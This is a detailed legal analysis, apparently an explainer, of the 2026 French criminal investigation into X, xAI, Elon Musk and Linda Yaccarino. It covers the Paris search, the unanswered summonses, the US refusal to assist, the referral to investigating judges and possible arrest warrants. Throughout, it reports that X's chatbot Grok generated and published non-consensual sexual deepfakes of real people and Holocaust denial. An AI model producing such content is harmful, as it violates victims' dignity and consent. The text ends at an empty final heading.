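Child abuse images are the obvious candidate for the second requirement, because possessing them is illegal. An account that advertises a collection for sale would fit the article well. Because the French text uses the word *cession*, or transfer, the fit is weaker for a user who posts an image for anyone to see, without payment or exchange. X would certainly quote article 111-4, reproduced in Ineris' *Code pénal* (2022), which states that criminal law "is of strict interpretation".

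Mullenex, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in London, fears that prosecutors will use the article as a catch-all against any platform that carries illegal content and has broken some rule. A late moderation report seems to have little to do with knowledge of a particular abuse video. Platforms have no general duty to monitor everything users post, so poor moderation alone should not prove knowledge. A platform's failure to act on repeated reports about the same account would be much better evidence.

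EU law offers X another defence. Member states must notify the Commission of draft rules on online services, and France did not notify the 2023 law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a state cannot enforce a technical rule against individuals if it failed to give the required notice. It is disputed whether this law needed notification. An investigating judge has already rejected the argument in cases brought under the article and refused to refer the question to the Court of Justice. Mullenex still thinks the argument has a real prospect of success, and also suggests that the offence may unjustifiably restrict the free movement of services.

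Paris prosecutors have used the article against other platforms, including in the Telegram case. According to Mullenex, none of these prosecutions had succeeded by late March 2026. So no court has yet resolved the main doubts about what the offence covers, and X's lawyers would have good reason to raise them.

### X's reply

X answered the same day through its Global Government Affairs account, describing the case as an investigation of "alleged manipulation of algorithms and purported fraudulent data extraction", according to The Express Tribune's *French police raid X offices, summon Musk in widening probe* (2026). Those were the two offences from July 2025. X did not mention Grok, the Holocaust, deepfakes or child abuse images. Leaving these out made it easier to present the search as an attack on free speech, since few people would defend child abuse images as free speech.

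X said that the prosecutors were trying to put pressure on its senior managers in the United States by targeting the French company and its employees, "who are not the focus of this investigation". The prosecutors seem to agree with the last part, since they summoned the employees only as witnesses and had announced in July that the case was against the company and individuals. But French investigators may search the premises of anyone who appears to hold relevant evidence, even if they don't suspect that person of anything.

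X's complaint about pressure is stronger. In the communiqué, the Parquet de Paris called its approach "constructive" and said it ultimately aimed to ensure that X complied with French law, insofar as it operates in France. It invited the managers to explain what they planned to change. Regulators usually talk this way, but a criminal investigation is supposed to establish whether somebody committed an offence. A company may reasonably feel that prosecutors are using the threat of prison to negotiate its moderation policy.

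French prosecutors can ask an offender to put things right instead of prosecuting, although this is mostly for minor offences. An invitation to discuss improvements also gives X a way to reduce its legal risk. But that approach is hard to reconcile with suspected offences that carry up to ten years in prison. If the prosecutors believe that managers knowingly helped people distribute child abuse images, better behaviour in future would not be an adequate response.

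X complained that the prosecutors had ignored established procedures for obtaining evidence under international treaties. Cyber Daily quoted the company as saying these procedures are "well known and used on a daily basis". X was referring to mutual legal assistance, through which France can ask the United States to collect evidence there.

French investigators can search an office in Paris without American help, but using a computer there to reach data abroad raises harder legal questions. Article 57-1 of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets them use the computer to access data stored on another system. If they already know that the data are abroad, they must respect the conditions in France's international agreements. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which binds France and the United States, allows access to stored data abroad if the data are public or if someone with lawful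 authority to disclose them consents. If the gendarmes used a Paris employee's laptop to copy private files from American servers without such consent, X could have a serious complaint. There is no public evidence that they did so.

X had refused a direct request for its algorithm in July 2025. That refusal weakens this objection politically more than legally, because a company that wants the treaty procedure can consistently refuse a direct request. But the procedure depends on the other state's cooperation, and in April the US Department of Justice declined to help.

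X called the search "an abusive act of law enforcement theatre" and said it had political objectives, according to eNCA's *X hits back after France summons Musk, raids offices in deepfake probe*. X's main evidence was that the prosecutors had publicised the search widely.

Investigations in France are secret, but article 11 of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets a prosecutor publish objective facts about them, for instance to prevent the spread of inaccurate information. The prosecutor must not assess the strength of the accusations. The communiqué mostly follows these rules, describing the steps taken and listing the offences. The remark to journalists about Grok's failure to comply with French law breaks them because, as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, it presents as established something the investigation was meant to find out.

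The prosecutors had an ordinary reason to search, since X had refused to provide evidence they had asked for. Publicity does not show that the search had no real purpose. Its results would be a better test of X's accusation, but it is still not known whether the search produced anything useful.

X denied wrongdoing, calling the allegations "baseless" and saying that the investigation "distorts French law, circumvents due process, and endangers free speech", according to TASS. It added that the French authorities would not intimidate it. The claim about distorting the law is serious for the computer offences, where the Cour de cassation's 2020 decision favours X. It is much weaker for the sexual deepfakes, which Parliament had explicitly banned less than two years earlier. X did not distinguish between the two kinds of offence. Its French lawyer, Kami Haeri, declined to comment to the Associated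 Press.

Musk shared X's statement and called the search "a political attack". Yaccarino called it "a political vendetta against Americans", according to The European Conservative's *Police Raid on X Paris Offices*. Neither addressed the suspected offences in these comments. Éric Bothorel, a member of the president's party whose report had helped to start the case, welcomed the search, which made the accusation of political motives a little easier to believe. He wrote on X that he was glad to see his complaint "yielding results" and that nobody in France is above the law. He was entitled to say this, but his complaint was about the algorithm, and the search does not show that he was right about it.

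### Challenging the search in court

By early December 2026, no court challenge to the search had become public, though X still had time to bring one. Under *Article 802-2 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure*, as translated by French Business Law, an occupant who has not been prosecuted can seek annulment from six months after a search until one year after learning of it. For an occupant who learned of the search the day it happened, this period runs from 3 August 2026 to 3 February 2027.

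X's French company could use this procedure to challenge the search because it occupied the offices but is not one of the three companies that the prosecutors want under formal investigation. It would see only the documents about the search, and the investigation would continue in the meantime. Those documents would probably include the judge's authorisation and the list of seized items, so X could learn more about the search than the prosecutors have made public.

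## February to April 2026: the summons to Musk and the American refusal to help

### The summonses

On the day they searched X's offices, Paris prosecutors announced that they had summoned Musk and Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on 20 April. They also summoned X employees to appear as witnesses between 20 and 24 April.

The prosecutors needed to question managers because French law makes a company liable only through the people who run or represent it. Yaccarino was chief executive, so she is presumably the de jure manager and Musk the de facto one. Their answers could help establish who decided to change the ranking of posts or replace the tools that detect child abuse images. Musk could also explain why Grok's image editing stayed on in January, after Yaccarino had left.

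A voluntary interview gives investigators little power over a suspect, who can stay silent or leave. Officers must begin by explaining which offence they suspect and when and where they think it took place. X had complained in July 2025 that it did not know the specific allegations, so Musk's lawyers might have learned more about them if he had attended.

A suspect who attends a voluntary interview risks being taken into custody. French police can hold a person for 24 hours, which a prosecutor can extend to 48, if they have plausible reasons to suspect an offence that carries a prison sentence. All the offences on the prosecutors' list do. Custody must also be the only way to achieve one of the aims set out in the law, such as preventing pressure on witnesses. A suspect's silence is not a ground for custody.

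France's legal assistance treaty with the United States offers some protection to suspects who travel to answer a document served under it. They cannot be detained or prosecuted for any prior acts, according to the State Department's summary, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with France on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000). Read literally, this rule would have let Musk go home after the interview. However, agreements of this kind usually exclude the acts named in the summons, and it is not clear that France served Musk under the treaty.

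Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, saw no real chance that France would arrest Musk, but still thought a lawyer should advise against the trip. That seems right, because Musk had little to gain from the interview that his lawyers could not get later from the case file, and even a small risk of custody would have outweighed that benefit.

### The absences of 20 April

Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended, and neither has publicly given a legal reason for staying away. The prosecutors noted "the absence of the first people summoned" without naming anyone, according to an AFP story, *Elon Musk snubs Paris prosecutors' summons over X and Grok*. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026) reported that neither X nor eMed, the company where Yaccarino now works, responded to questions from the Associated Press.

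Their absence had few immediate consequences. French police could not fetch them from the United States, and a suspect's absence is not evidence of guilt. But prosecutors had no account from the two people they most wanted to hear, so they had to rely on documents and other witnesses to establish who made the decisions.

The employees may have been more useful. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk skips voluntary interview for French investigation into X and Grok* reported that interviews with current and former staff were due to take up the whole week. Police can keep a witness for no more than four hours, and witnesses do not take an oath at this stage. French staff could still explain, for example, which American managers received complaints from the French authorities and how those managers responded. It is not publicly known how many employees attended or what they said.

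### The message about the companies' value

On 17 March, about five weeks before the interviews, the prosecutors wrote separately to the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Le Monde revealed this on 20 March and the prosecutors confirmed it the next day. CP24's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026), an AFP story, quotes their suspicion that the controversy over Grok's sexual deepfakes "may have been deliberately generated" to inflate the value of X and xAI. The suspected motive was the stock market listing planned for June 2026, after the merger with SpaceX. The prosecutors added that X was "clearly losing momentum" at the time, according to Petrequin.

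The messages relayed a suspicion and were separate from France's requests for help with its own case. The evidence came from open sources, according to The Connexion's *Elon Musk criticises French officials after they share information with US counterparts*. It included posts in which Musk defended Grok's permissive image policies and showed the app near the top of download charts. Musk had also apparently shared an AI-generated picture of Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, in a bikini. Le Monde reported that the prosecutors thought several of his posts encouraged people to make non-consensual images.

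AFP's story also cites figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower showing that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than on the same days in December. The rise is consistent with the controversy attracting users, but the figures do not show that it caused the whole increase. X had launched a new image feature at the end of December, and there is no comparison with other chatbots.

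Public evidence supports very little of the theory. Musk promoted Grok's image editing during the controversy, and more people downloaded the app. No public evidence shows that he or anyone else planned the controversy to raise the companies' value, or that it did. X and xAI had no stock market price that could reveal an effect, and SpaceX's purchase of xAI was a deal between two companies that Musk controlled. The controversy also hurt the companies, because it led X to restrict the image function and left SpaceX with large legal risks.

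Even a deliberate publicity stunt would not necessarily be securities fraud under American law, since people who download an app because of a scandal are still real users. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody deceived investors, for example by concealing why usage had risen or how long the rise was likely to last. Musk's earlier securities cases involved much more direct statements. In 2018, he and Tesla agreed to pay a total of $40 million after he posted about taking the company private at well above its share price. In March 2026, a US court found that he had misled investors during his purchase of Twitter.

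Musk replied in French to AFP's post about the messages, calling the French officials "mentally retarded". His reply did not address the evidence, though the evidence was thin and left little to rebut. X's lawyer in France was not immediately available to comment.

No American investigation based on the messages has become public, and the French prosecutors did not include a financial offence in their May list. The judges could still examine a financial motive, according to Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*, which cites Le Monde.

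Musk's posts could matter more in the French investigation than in Washington. They would help to prove intent if they showed that he knew Grok was publishing sexual pictures of people who had not consented and that he encouraged users to ask for more, which depends largely on the posts' wording and dates. A joke picture of himself in a bikini shows only that he knew Grok could make such pictures.

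### How France asks the United States for evidence

France and the United States signed their mutual legal assistance treaty in Paris in December 1998. Under the treaty, a request should go through these steps:

1. **The request.** A French prosecutor or investigating judge describes the case and the help needed in writing, and can set a deadline. A summons to appear in France must reach the American authorities at least 50 days before the appointment. The Paris prosecutors announced the April interviews 76 days ahead, so they left enough time to use this channel.
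2. **Transmission.** The prosecutor's request goes to the French justice ministry, which sends it to the US attorney general or a delegate. In practice, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs handles it.
3. **The decision.** The Americans can refuse if the request concerns a political offence, or if helping would damage US sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. They can also postpone a request that would interfere with an American case. Before refusing, they must consult the French ministry about whether they could help under certain conditions.
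4. **Execution.** If the department accepts, American authorities collect the evidence under American law. That can mean a court order for documents, a search or an interview. A witness can claim any immunity or privilege available in the United States, and French officials can normally attend if they ask to.
5. **Return.** The evidence goes back through the same channel. The Americans can require the French to keep it confidential or to use it only in the case described in the request.

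The listed grounds for refusal do not include the conduct being legal in the United States. This matters for Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France but generally protected speech in America. A search still needs enough evidence to justify it under American law.

### The Justice Department's refusal

The US Justice Department rejected several French requests, including attempts to compel interviews with Musk and other executives, in a two-page letter to the French justice ministry. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, dated the letter to Friday 17 April, three days before the interviews. Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) gives Saturday 18 April, but the Journal published its story that day, so Friday is more likely.

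American officials called the case "politically charged" and accused France of "wrongfully regulating through prosecution the business activities of a social media platform". They also argued that France was trying to regulate a public square in a way contrary to the First Amendment, which protects free speech under the US Constitution.

The Justice Department had taken X's side, as the State Department did in July 2025, but this time the support had practical consequences. An official at xAI, X's parent company, thanked the department for rejecting an effort to make "our CEO and several employees" sit for interviews, and asked France to drop the case. X had complained in February that the prosecutors were avoiding the treaty procedure, which they had now tried without success.

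The Paris prosecutors told Reuters on 18 April that they had no knowledge of the letter. They also answered that the French constitution guarantees the separation of powers and an independent judiciary (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). They quite possibly had not seen the letter, because the department had addressed it to the ministry.

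Their answer about independence was incomplete, however, because the European Court of Human Rights has held that French prosecutors are not independent enough of the government to act as judges when someone is detained. A better answer to the American accusation is that ministers are banned from giving prosecutors instructions in individual cases, and no public evidence shows that a minister broke that ban in this one.

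#### Treaty or free-speech policy?

The published passages of the letter do not cite an article of the treaty. One of the treaty's two grounds for refusal fits the American argument better than the other.

The political offence ground fits this case badly. Lawyers use the term for crimes such as treason and sedition, and for some violence connected with an uprising. The American government's belief that the prosecutors have political motives does not make distributing child abuse images a political offence.

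The "essential interests" ground is much broader. The United States can reasonably regard free speech as an essential interest, and the treaty leaves that judgment to the state receiving the request. The refusal is therefore probably defensible under the treaty, even though it is based on free-speech policy.

The free-speech argument is fairly strong for the recommendation algorithm, because American courts treat at least some decisions about how to arrange other people's posts as protected expression. It is also strong for Holocaust denial, but weak for child abuse images, which the First Amendment does not protect. Since May 2025, federal law has also made it a crime to publish certain intimate deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent.

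The department could have offered help limited to the offences that both countries punish. The treaty provides for such compromises, and the department's cooperation against the deepfake site CFake a few weeks later suggests it did not object to the French deepfake law itself. It is unclear whether the two governments discussed limited help before the refusal. The French justice ministry did not answer Reuters' request for comment.

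The accusation of "regulating through prosecution" has some basis in the prosecutors' statements about compliance, which the Parquet de Paris repeated in its May communiqué. A prosecutor can want compliance and still have good grounds to suspect a crime, but the wording made it easier for Washington to describe the case as regulation.

### What France can obtain without American help

The refusal blocked France's main way of getting evidence held in the United States. The most important missing evidence is probably in the companies' internal messages and records. France can still try several other sources.

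Anything lawfully seized in the Paris search is already in the file. Investigators can question X's French employees and people whom Grok digitally undressed, and former staff in the United States can choose to talk to them. Grok's posts and the dates of X's restrictions are public. The lawsuits in Virginia and Oregon may also make internal documents public if the companies have to produce them in court. According to Brussels Signal, French authorities had already shared parts of their file with the attorneys general of California and New York, but that does not oblige either state to send anything back.

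France can also approach foreign companies directly. The French Ministry of Justice's *Circulaire relative à l'accès aux données détenues par les fournisseurs de services* (2026), issued a week before the interviews, tells prosecutors to ask providers directly, including those abroad, for data that identify or locate users. For the content of messages, prosecutors can ask for voluntary disclosure or use special powers such as interception and remote access. If a company refuses, they may need the treaty procedure. Where an agreement allows it, they can first ask for the data to be frozen to prevent deletion.

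These methods suit an investigation of X's users better than one of X's managers. Knowing who owns an account can help prove that a user distributed child abuse images, which is one part of the complicity case, but it does not show what X's managers knew.

Ireland could be more useful, because X has its European headquarters there. France can ask the Irish authorities for documents held in Dublin without involving the US government. From August 2026, a new EU regulation on electronic evidence also lets French authorities send orders to a provider's representative in another member state. The regulation is designed mainly for data about a service's users, so X would probably resist an order for its managers' emails. If the important decisions were made in the United States, the records may not be in Dublin.

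The prosecutors can therefore probably show what Grok published and what users did with it. Proving what Musk knew will be much harder without American help, unless the seized computers or a cooperative witness provide the evidence.

### The Telegram comparison

The same cybercrime section had much more leverage over Pavel Durov. French police arrested the Telegram founder when he landed at Le Bourget airport outside Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later, investigating judges placed him under formal investigation and set bail at €5 million, according to Fortune's *French prosecutors charge Telegram founder Pavel Durov with 'complicity' in illegal acts* (2024). They also barred him from leaving France.

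The suspected offences in both the X and Telegram cases include running a platform for illicit transactions and complicity in distributing child abuse images. The Telegram case also covers drug trafficking and refusing to give the authorities information. It concerns what Telegram let its users do, whereas part of the X case concerns material made by the company's own software, Grok.

Telegram's conduct was in some ways worse than X's. Before the arrest, the company routinely ignored official requests while criminals traded openly on the app. Uren argues that X enforces rules, though imperfectly, and that amplifying its owner's politics is far less serious than letting criminal markets flourish. This is a fair criticism of the algorithm case, but it is less convincing for Grok's sexual deepfakes, which X's own chatbot account published in very large numbers.

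Uren also stresses that Durov is a French citizen, while Musk is an American with the US government behind him. But French police can arrest foreigners in France too, so the decisive difference is that Durov went there and Musk did not. American support would make arresting Musk more damaging diplomatically, and the prosecutors have already lost access to evidence because of it.

The pressure on Durov seems to have partly worked. He first blamed the French authorities for not alerting Telegram to criminal activity. But when judges questioned him in December 2024, he told them he had "realised the seriousness of all the allegations", according to eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations*. He denied creating the app for criminals and promised stronger moderation.

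Telegram cooperated more after Durov's arrest, according to sources in organised crime cases quoted in *Telegram's Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025), an AFP story published by Free Malaysia Today. These sources have an interest in presenting the arrest as a success, but Telegram did change its terms within a month of the arrest to allow it to give the authorities data on more kinds of suspects.

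The criminal case against Durov has moved slowly. From July 2025 the judges let him spend up to two weeks at a time in the United Arab Emirates, and they lifted the remaining travel restrictions that November. His lawyers have challenged the charges in the Paris court of appeal and disputed the case's constitutionality. He was questioned for a fourth time in July 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Дурова в четвертый раз допросили в Париже по делу 2024 года* (2026), which cites Le Figaro. Nearly two years after his arrest, the case had still not reached trial.

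Durov publicly supported Musk on the day of the missed interviews, accusing "Macron's France" of using criminal investigations to suppress free speech and privacy. Durov has a personal stake, since he could go to prison if the same prosecutors succeed in their case against him.

### Should prosecutors pursue executives personally?

The best argument for pursuing executives is that a fine may matter little to a company of this size, while a manager who might go to prison has a stronger reason to take the case seriously. The fines X Corp risks for the computer offences are small compared with the one the European Commission has already imposed on X.

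The justice ministry encourages this approach. In an April circular, it asks prosecutors to alert specialised offices, including the Paris cybercrime section, to companies that systematically refuse requests. It suggests complicity, criminal conspiracy and the illicit platform offence as possible grounds for prosecuting their managers. The circular does not name X and concerns services that knowingly help criminals, but it shows that action against executives is now general French policy.

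One objection is that executives of large networks rarely know about a particular illegal post. If prosecutors treat general awareness of abuse as enough, almost any head of a large platform could become a suspect. Managers would then have good reason to remove anything doubtful, including lawful speech. Less democratic governments can also use the threat of prosecution to get content removed. In 2021, Apple and Google removed an opposition voting app after Russia threatened to prosecute their local employees.

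Personal summonses can also make evidence harder to get. A company might hand over documents to settle a regulatory dispute, but its lawyers will be much more careful if its owner could go to prison because of them. The Justice Department objected specifically to the attempt to question Musk and his colleagues. It might also have refused a request for documents alone, given how broadly it criticised the case, but that request would have been harder to describe as an attack on American executives.

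Uren thinks the outcome of the criminal case matters less than it seems, because the EU can impose large fines under the Digital Services Act without meeting the criminal standard of proof. Such fines are probably the better way to deal with a biased algorithm or poor moderation. They don't fully replace prosecution where a manager knowingly let a crime continue, because a fine does not establish anyone's personal guilt.

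Personal prosecution therefore makes most sense for decisions that a particular executive made or knowingly approved. Leaving Grok's image editing on after the complaints in early January could be such a decision, if investigators can show that Musk made it. The case for prosecuting Yaccarino is harder to assess because prosecutors have not said which of her decisions they suspect.

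## From May 2026: the case before investigating judges

### The application of 6 May

On 6 May 2026, sixteen days after Musk and Yaccarino missed their interviews, the Paris prosecutor's office (*Parquet de Paris*) handed the case to investigating judges. It did so through an introductory application (*réquisitoire introductif*), the document that opens a judicial investigation, and announced the move in a communiqué the next day.

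The prosecutors had probably done about as much as they could alone. The two main suspects lived in the United States, and in France only a judge can issue an arrest warrant. Handing the case to investigating judges, who are independent of the government, also gives France a better answer to the American complaint about politically motivated prosecutors.

Prosecutors lost the power to drop the case when it went to investigating judges. Even if X now made every change the prosecutors had hoped for in February, the judges would still have to decide whether anybody had committed an offence, and later compliance is not a ground for dismissal.

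The May list has ten suspected offences in nine entries, because the first entry combines possession and distribution of child abuse images. The prosecutors kept all seven offences from the February list and added three: unlawful collection of personal data, processing personal data without adequate security, and breach of the secrecy of correspondence. Readers who rely on Hendrix's English chronology may count four additions, because its February list omits the offence of running an illicit platform.

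### The three new suspicions

The communiqué gives no article numbers, but its wording matches three provisions in the Penal Code's chapter on privacy and personal data.

| Suspected offence | Article | Maximum for an individual | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means | 226-18 | 5 years and €300,000 | €1.5 million |
| Processing personal data without the required security measures | 226-17 | 5 years and €300,000 | €1.5 million |
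| Breach of the secrecy of electronic correspondence | 226-15 | 1 year and €45,000 | €225,000 |

None of the three offences is listed as committed by an organised group. They do not raise the maximum sentence, because the suspects already faced up to ten years for other offences on the list.

The prosecutors have not said what conduct by X prompted any of these suspicions. One guess is that they come from seized documents or from something an employee said, since they became public after the February search and the April witness interviews. Another is that prosecutors are looking at the same facts under several headings, since the communiqué lists the new suspicions around the older one of fraudulent data extraction.

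#### Collecting personal data

Article 226-18 covers any unfair collection of data, not only theft or hacking. The Cour de cassation held in 2006 that gathering people's email addresses from public web pages without their knowledge was unfair because it gave them no chance to object. In 2024 it held that collection can be unfair even when some of the data were freely available online.

These decisions could matter for Grok. In 2024 X used Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot, under a setting that was on by default. Ireland's data protection authority took X to court that August, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August. In April 2025 the authority opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training. If the French suspicion concerns the same practice, prosecutors could argue that people who wrote posts for other users to read did not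 expect X to use those posts to train a chatbot. X could reply that its users had accepted its terms and could switch the setting off.

Photographs of identifiable people are personal data too, so the suspicion could instead concern the photographs of people whom users asked Grok to undress. This would add little to the deepfake offence when the resulting picture is sexual, but it might help prosecutors when a court does not consider the picture sexual, for example if it shows someone in an opaque bikini.

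#### Processing data without adequate security

Article 226-17 refers to specific duties in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. These include protecting data against unauthorised access, building privacy into a service from the start, and keeping records of how the company uses data. A data leak is neither required for the offence nor proof that the company committed it.

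Unlike the neighbouring article 226-16, article 226-17 does not expressly cover negligence, so prosecutors should have to show that somebody knowingly left out the required measures. An engineer's warning that a manager ignored would be good evidence of this, but an ordinary programming mistake would not.

A possible example of poor privacy design came to light in August 2025, when search engines were found to have indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok because the button for sharing a conversation created a public web page. Users had pressed the button themselves, but many presumably wanted to send a link to one person. Nothing public connects this incident with the French case.

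#### The secrecy of correspondence

Article 226-15 punishes anyone who, in bad faith, intercepts, diverts, uses or discloses electronic correspondence. Private messages between X users count as correspondence, but public posts do not, because they are addressed to everybody. French communications law bans analysing messages for advertising or to improve a service unless the user has expressly agreed, and the company must renew that consent at least once a year. If the company deliberately broke this rule, for example by having its software read a woman's private message to a friend about an illness to choose advertisements for her, prosecutors might treat that as using her correspondence in bad faith.

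No public evidence shows that X did anything like this. The suspicion could also concern employees reading particular users' messages, or X passing messages to someone else. It probably does not concern scanning for child abuse images, because the same prosecutors complained in February that X was finding too few of them.

Misuse of private messages is the hardest of the three additions to assess, because it would happen inside X, where only the company's records or staff could reveal it. Collecting and protecting data are part of X's ordinary business, and outsiders can see some of how it does this.

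X could reasonably object to the two data offences on the ground that French prosecutors are bypassing the Irish regulator. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads on its cross-border cases, and for X that country is Ireland. But the regulation lets member states keep their own criminal penalties, so this looks more like an argument against punishing X twice than a reason to stop the French case.

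### The request for formal investigation

The prosecutors asked the judges to place X Corp, xAI, X.AI Holdings Corp, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. According to the communiqué, the judges would first summon the five suspects and hear from them. If the suspects did not appear, the judges could issue a warrant "equivalent" to formal investigation.

The judges do not have to agree. They must find serious or consistent evidence against each suspect separately, and they can choose different offences for each. Yaccarino had left X before the episodes involving Grok, so a decision applying all ten offences to all five suspects would be hard to justify.

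A summons by letter must give the suspect between ten days' and two months' notice. It describes the facts and their legal classification, and the suspect's lawyer can read the file before the hearing. For Musk and X, this would be a considerable improvement on the preliminary investigation. If the judges decide that the evidence is too weak, they can hear a person named in the application only as an assisted witness. That status also gives access to the file and carries less legal risk, so Musk's lawyers would have reasons to attend even if he stayed in Texas, although they could not take his place at the hearing.

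#### Nobody was charged in May

Some English-language reports gave the impression that Musk had been charged, but the prosecutors had only asked judges to place him under formal investigation (*mise en examen*). Even if "charged" is accepted as a loose translation of that term, it did not describe Musk's status in May 2026.

The headline of Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026) is defensible because "seek" at least makes clear that this was a request. But the article then says that the prosecutors had opened an investigation "on charges including" complicity in possessing child abuse images, which sounds as though the charges already existed. The French phrase is *des chefs de*, which introduces the offences that the judges are to investigate. Hendrix's machine translation also translated it as "on the following charges". "Suspected offences" is a better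 description than "charges".

Arab News also included "disinformation" among the charges prosecutors wanted, but it is not on their list. The case had been a criminal investigation since January 2025, although Quartz wrote that it had been "upgraded" to one. The change in May was that investigating judges took charge, as Reuters correctly reported, adding that prosecutors were requesting formal investigation.

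### What a warrant would mean in the United States

Under article 131 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a French investigating judge can issue an arrest warrant (*mandat d'arrêt*) against a person who has fled or who lives outside France. The judge must first ask for the prosecutor's opinion, and the suspected offence must carry a prison sentence, as all ten in this case do.

The warrant orders police to find the suspect and bring them before the judge. If they cannot, they write a report of the unsuccessful search. Under article 134, the suspect then counts as being under formal investigation, but only for the judges' final decision on whether to send the case to trial. This prevents suspects from blocking a trial by staying away. It does not give them all the rights of ordinary formal investigation, and French courts have generally refused to let people evading a warrant use the rights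 of a party, such as asking for parts of the investigation to be annulled.

A warrant of this kind can be used against Musk and Yaccarino but not against the three companies. Police cannot arrest a company, and French law lets judges use no more coercion against a company's representative, when acting in that role, than against a witness. The communiqué does not cover what the judges should do if the companies ignore a summons.

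In the United States, the warrant would have no direct force, and American police would not arrest Musk merely because a French judge had asked. France would have to request extradition under the two countries' 1996 treaty, which creates several obstacles:

- The conduct must be punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. Distributing child abuse images meets this test, but denying the Holocaust does not.
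- The treaty does not oblige either country to extradite its own citizens. The American government may choose to surrender one, but Musk and Yaccarino are both American citizens.
- An American judge must find enough evidence to support the request. The French file may be weakest on what the two managers personally knew.
- The secretary of state makes the final decision.

The Justice Department refused to help France interview Musk, so the same administration is very unlikely to extradite him.

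Travel would be the main problem for Musk. If police arrested him in France, they would have to bring him before a judge promptly. The judge could place him under formal investigation and impose bail or a travel ban, as happened to Durov, or ask another judge to detain him. The Paris prosecutors could also circulate the warrant as a European arrest warrant, which other EU states must normally carry out. For child abuse images and computer crime, those states would not usually check whether the conduct was also an offence under their own law. Musk would then face almost as much risk of arrest in Germany, where Tesla has a factory near Berlin, as in France.

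Outside the EU, the effect would depend on each country's law and its relations with France. France could ask the police organisation Interpol for a red notice, a request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a suspect. Each country decides what legal force a notice has, and the United States does not treat one as sufficient for an arrest. Interpol's constitution also bars it from political matters, so Musk's lawyers would probably argue to Interpol that the case is political, as he has said since February.

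Johanna Brousse, who leads the cybercrime section, sees these limits on travel as the advantage of arrest warrants. But a warrant can restrict a suspect's travel for years without bringing the suspect to court. In April 2022, a French investigating judge issued an international arrest warrant for Carlos Ghosn, the former head of Renault, who stayed in Lebanon, which does not extradite its citizens. A warrant for Musk could easily end the same way and also cause a dispute with the US government.

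### e-Enfance joins the case

On 29 June, the child-protection association e-Enfance became the first civil party to announce that it had joined the judicial investigation, in *Pédocriminalité en ligne, contenus sexuels générés par IA* (2026). It did not say when it had joined. LDH and SOS Racisme had filed a complaint about Grok's Holocaust denial, but a complaint alone does not make an association a civil party, and neither group appears to have announced that it has joined. People whose photographs Grok altered can still join while the judges are investigating.

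e-Enfance relied on article 2-3 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which lets established child-protection associations act as civil parties over certain offences against minors. It could not use this article to pursue Holocaust denial or the misuse of adults' data. A suspect who becomes a party can challenge the association's right to take part, and the judges would then decide.

The association runs 3018, the French helpline for young victims of harassment and online abuse. Nearly a quarter of reports to the helpline in 2025 concerned sexual matters involving minors. More than a third of these were about sextortion, which means threatening to publish a victim's intimate images. About one in ten involved sexual content shared without consent. The figures explain why the association cares about the case, but they cover all platforms, so they don't measure how common such abuse is on X.

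Its knowledge of X comes from its other role, as a trusted flagger. Arcom gave it that status in November 2024, before any other French organisation. It complained to Arcom about detection, ignored reports and content blocked only in France, and said that X gave inadequate reasons for its decisions. Without reasons, a flagger cannot tell whether X thinks a picture is legal, has failed to find the post or has not looked at the report.

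e-Enfance's reports to X could be more useful to the judges than its criticism of the company, because they could show what X knew about a particular account. If e-Enfance reported an account, X acknowledged the report, and the account was still sharing images three weeks later, X could no longer say that nobody there had heard of it. The judges would still have to trace the report from a moderator to someone senior enough to make the company liable, and delay alone might not count as help. But a series of such dated reports would be much better evidence than a fall in X's overall numbers.

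As a civil party, e-Enfance can ask the judges to take particular investigative steps, such as questioning a former moderator. Once the judges have heard the association, its lawyer, Josée Israël, can also obtain copies from the file. The prosecutors want X and Musk placed under formal investigation, but that alone does not give them the same access. Until the judges give them a formal status in the case, e-Enfance can therefore know more about the evidence than they do, although they could gain access by answering a summons.

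### Johanna Brousse's book

JC Lattès was due to publish Brousse's book, *Cybercombattante*, on 2 September 2026. Five days earlier, Noude reported, drawing on published extracts, that she calls in the book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation and recounts her struggle with him. Brousse also writes about the pressure of such cases and says she has far more to lose than to gain.

She has worked on several of France's best-known internet cases. She led the investigation of Telegram and was involved in closing Coco, a chat site used by Dominique Pelicot, whom a French court convicted in 2024 of drugging his wife and inviting other men to rape her. A memoir by someone in her position would look strange without Musk. Prosecutors also argue for a side once a case is before judges, so they are not expected to be neutral about their own application.

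Even so, writing about Musk while the judges were considering that application was a mistake. French magistrates, who include prosecutors, have a duty of restraint in public. They are also not allowed to assess the strength of the accusations publicly, and it is difficult to argue that somebody should be placed under formal investigation without making such an assessment. Brousse has also read a file that Musk's lawyers probably haven't, so he cannot answer her on equal terms.

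X and Musk do not appear to have objected publicly to the book, although it would support their claims of political motives better than many of the arguments they have made. The legal consequences would probably be small. A defendant cannot challenge a French prosecutor for bias as they can a judge, and the decision about Musk no longer belongs to Brousse's office. Calling for formal investigation also falls short of declaring him guilty. If she did declare him guilty, he could sue under the civil law that protects the presumption of innocence.

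### The position in December 2026

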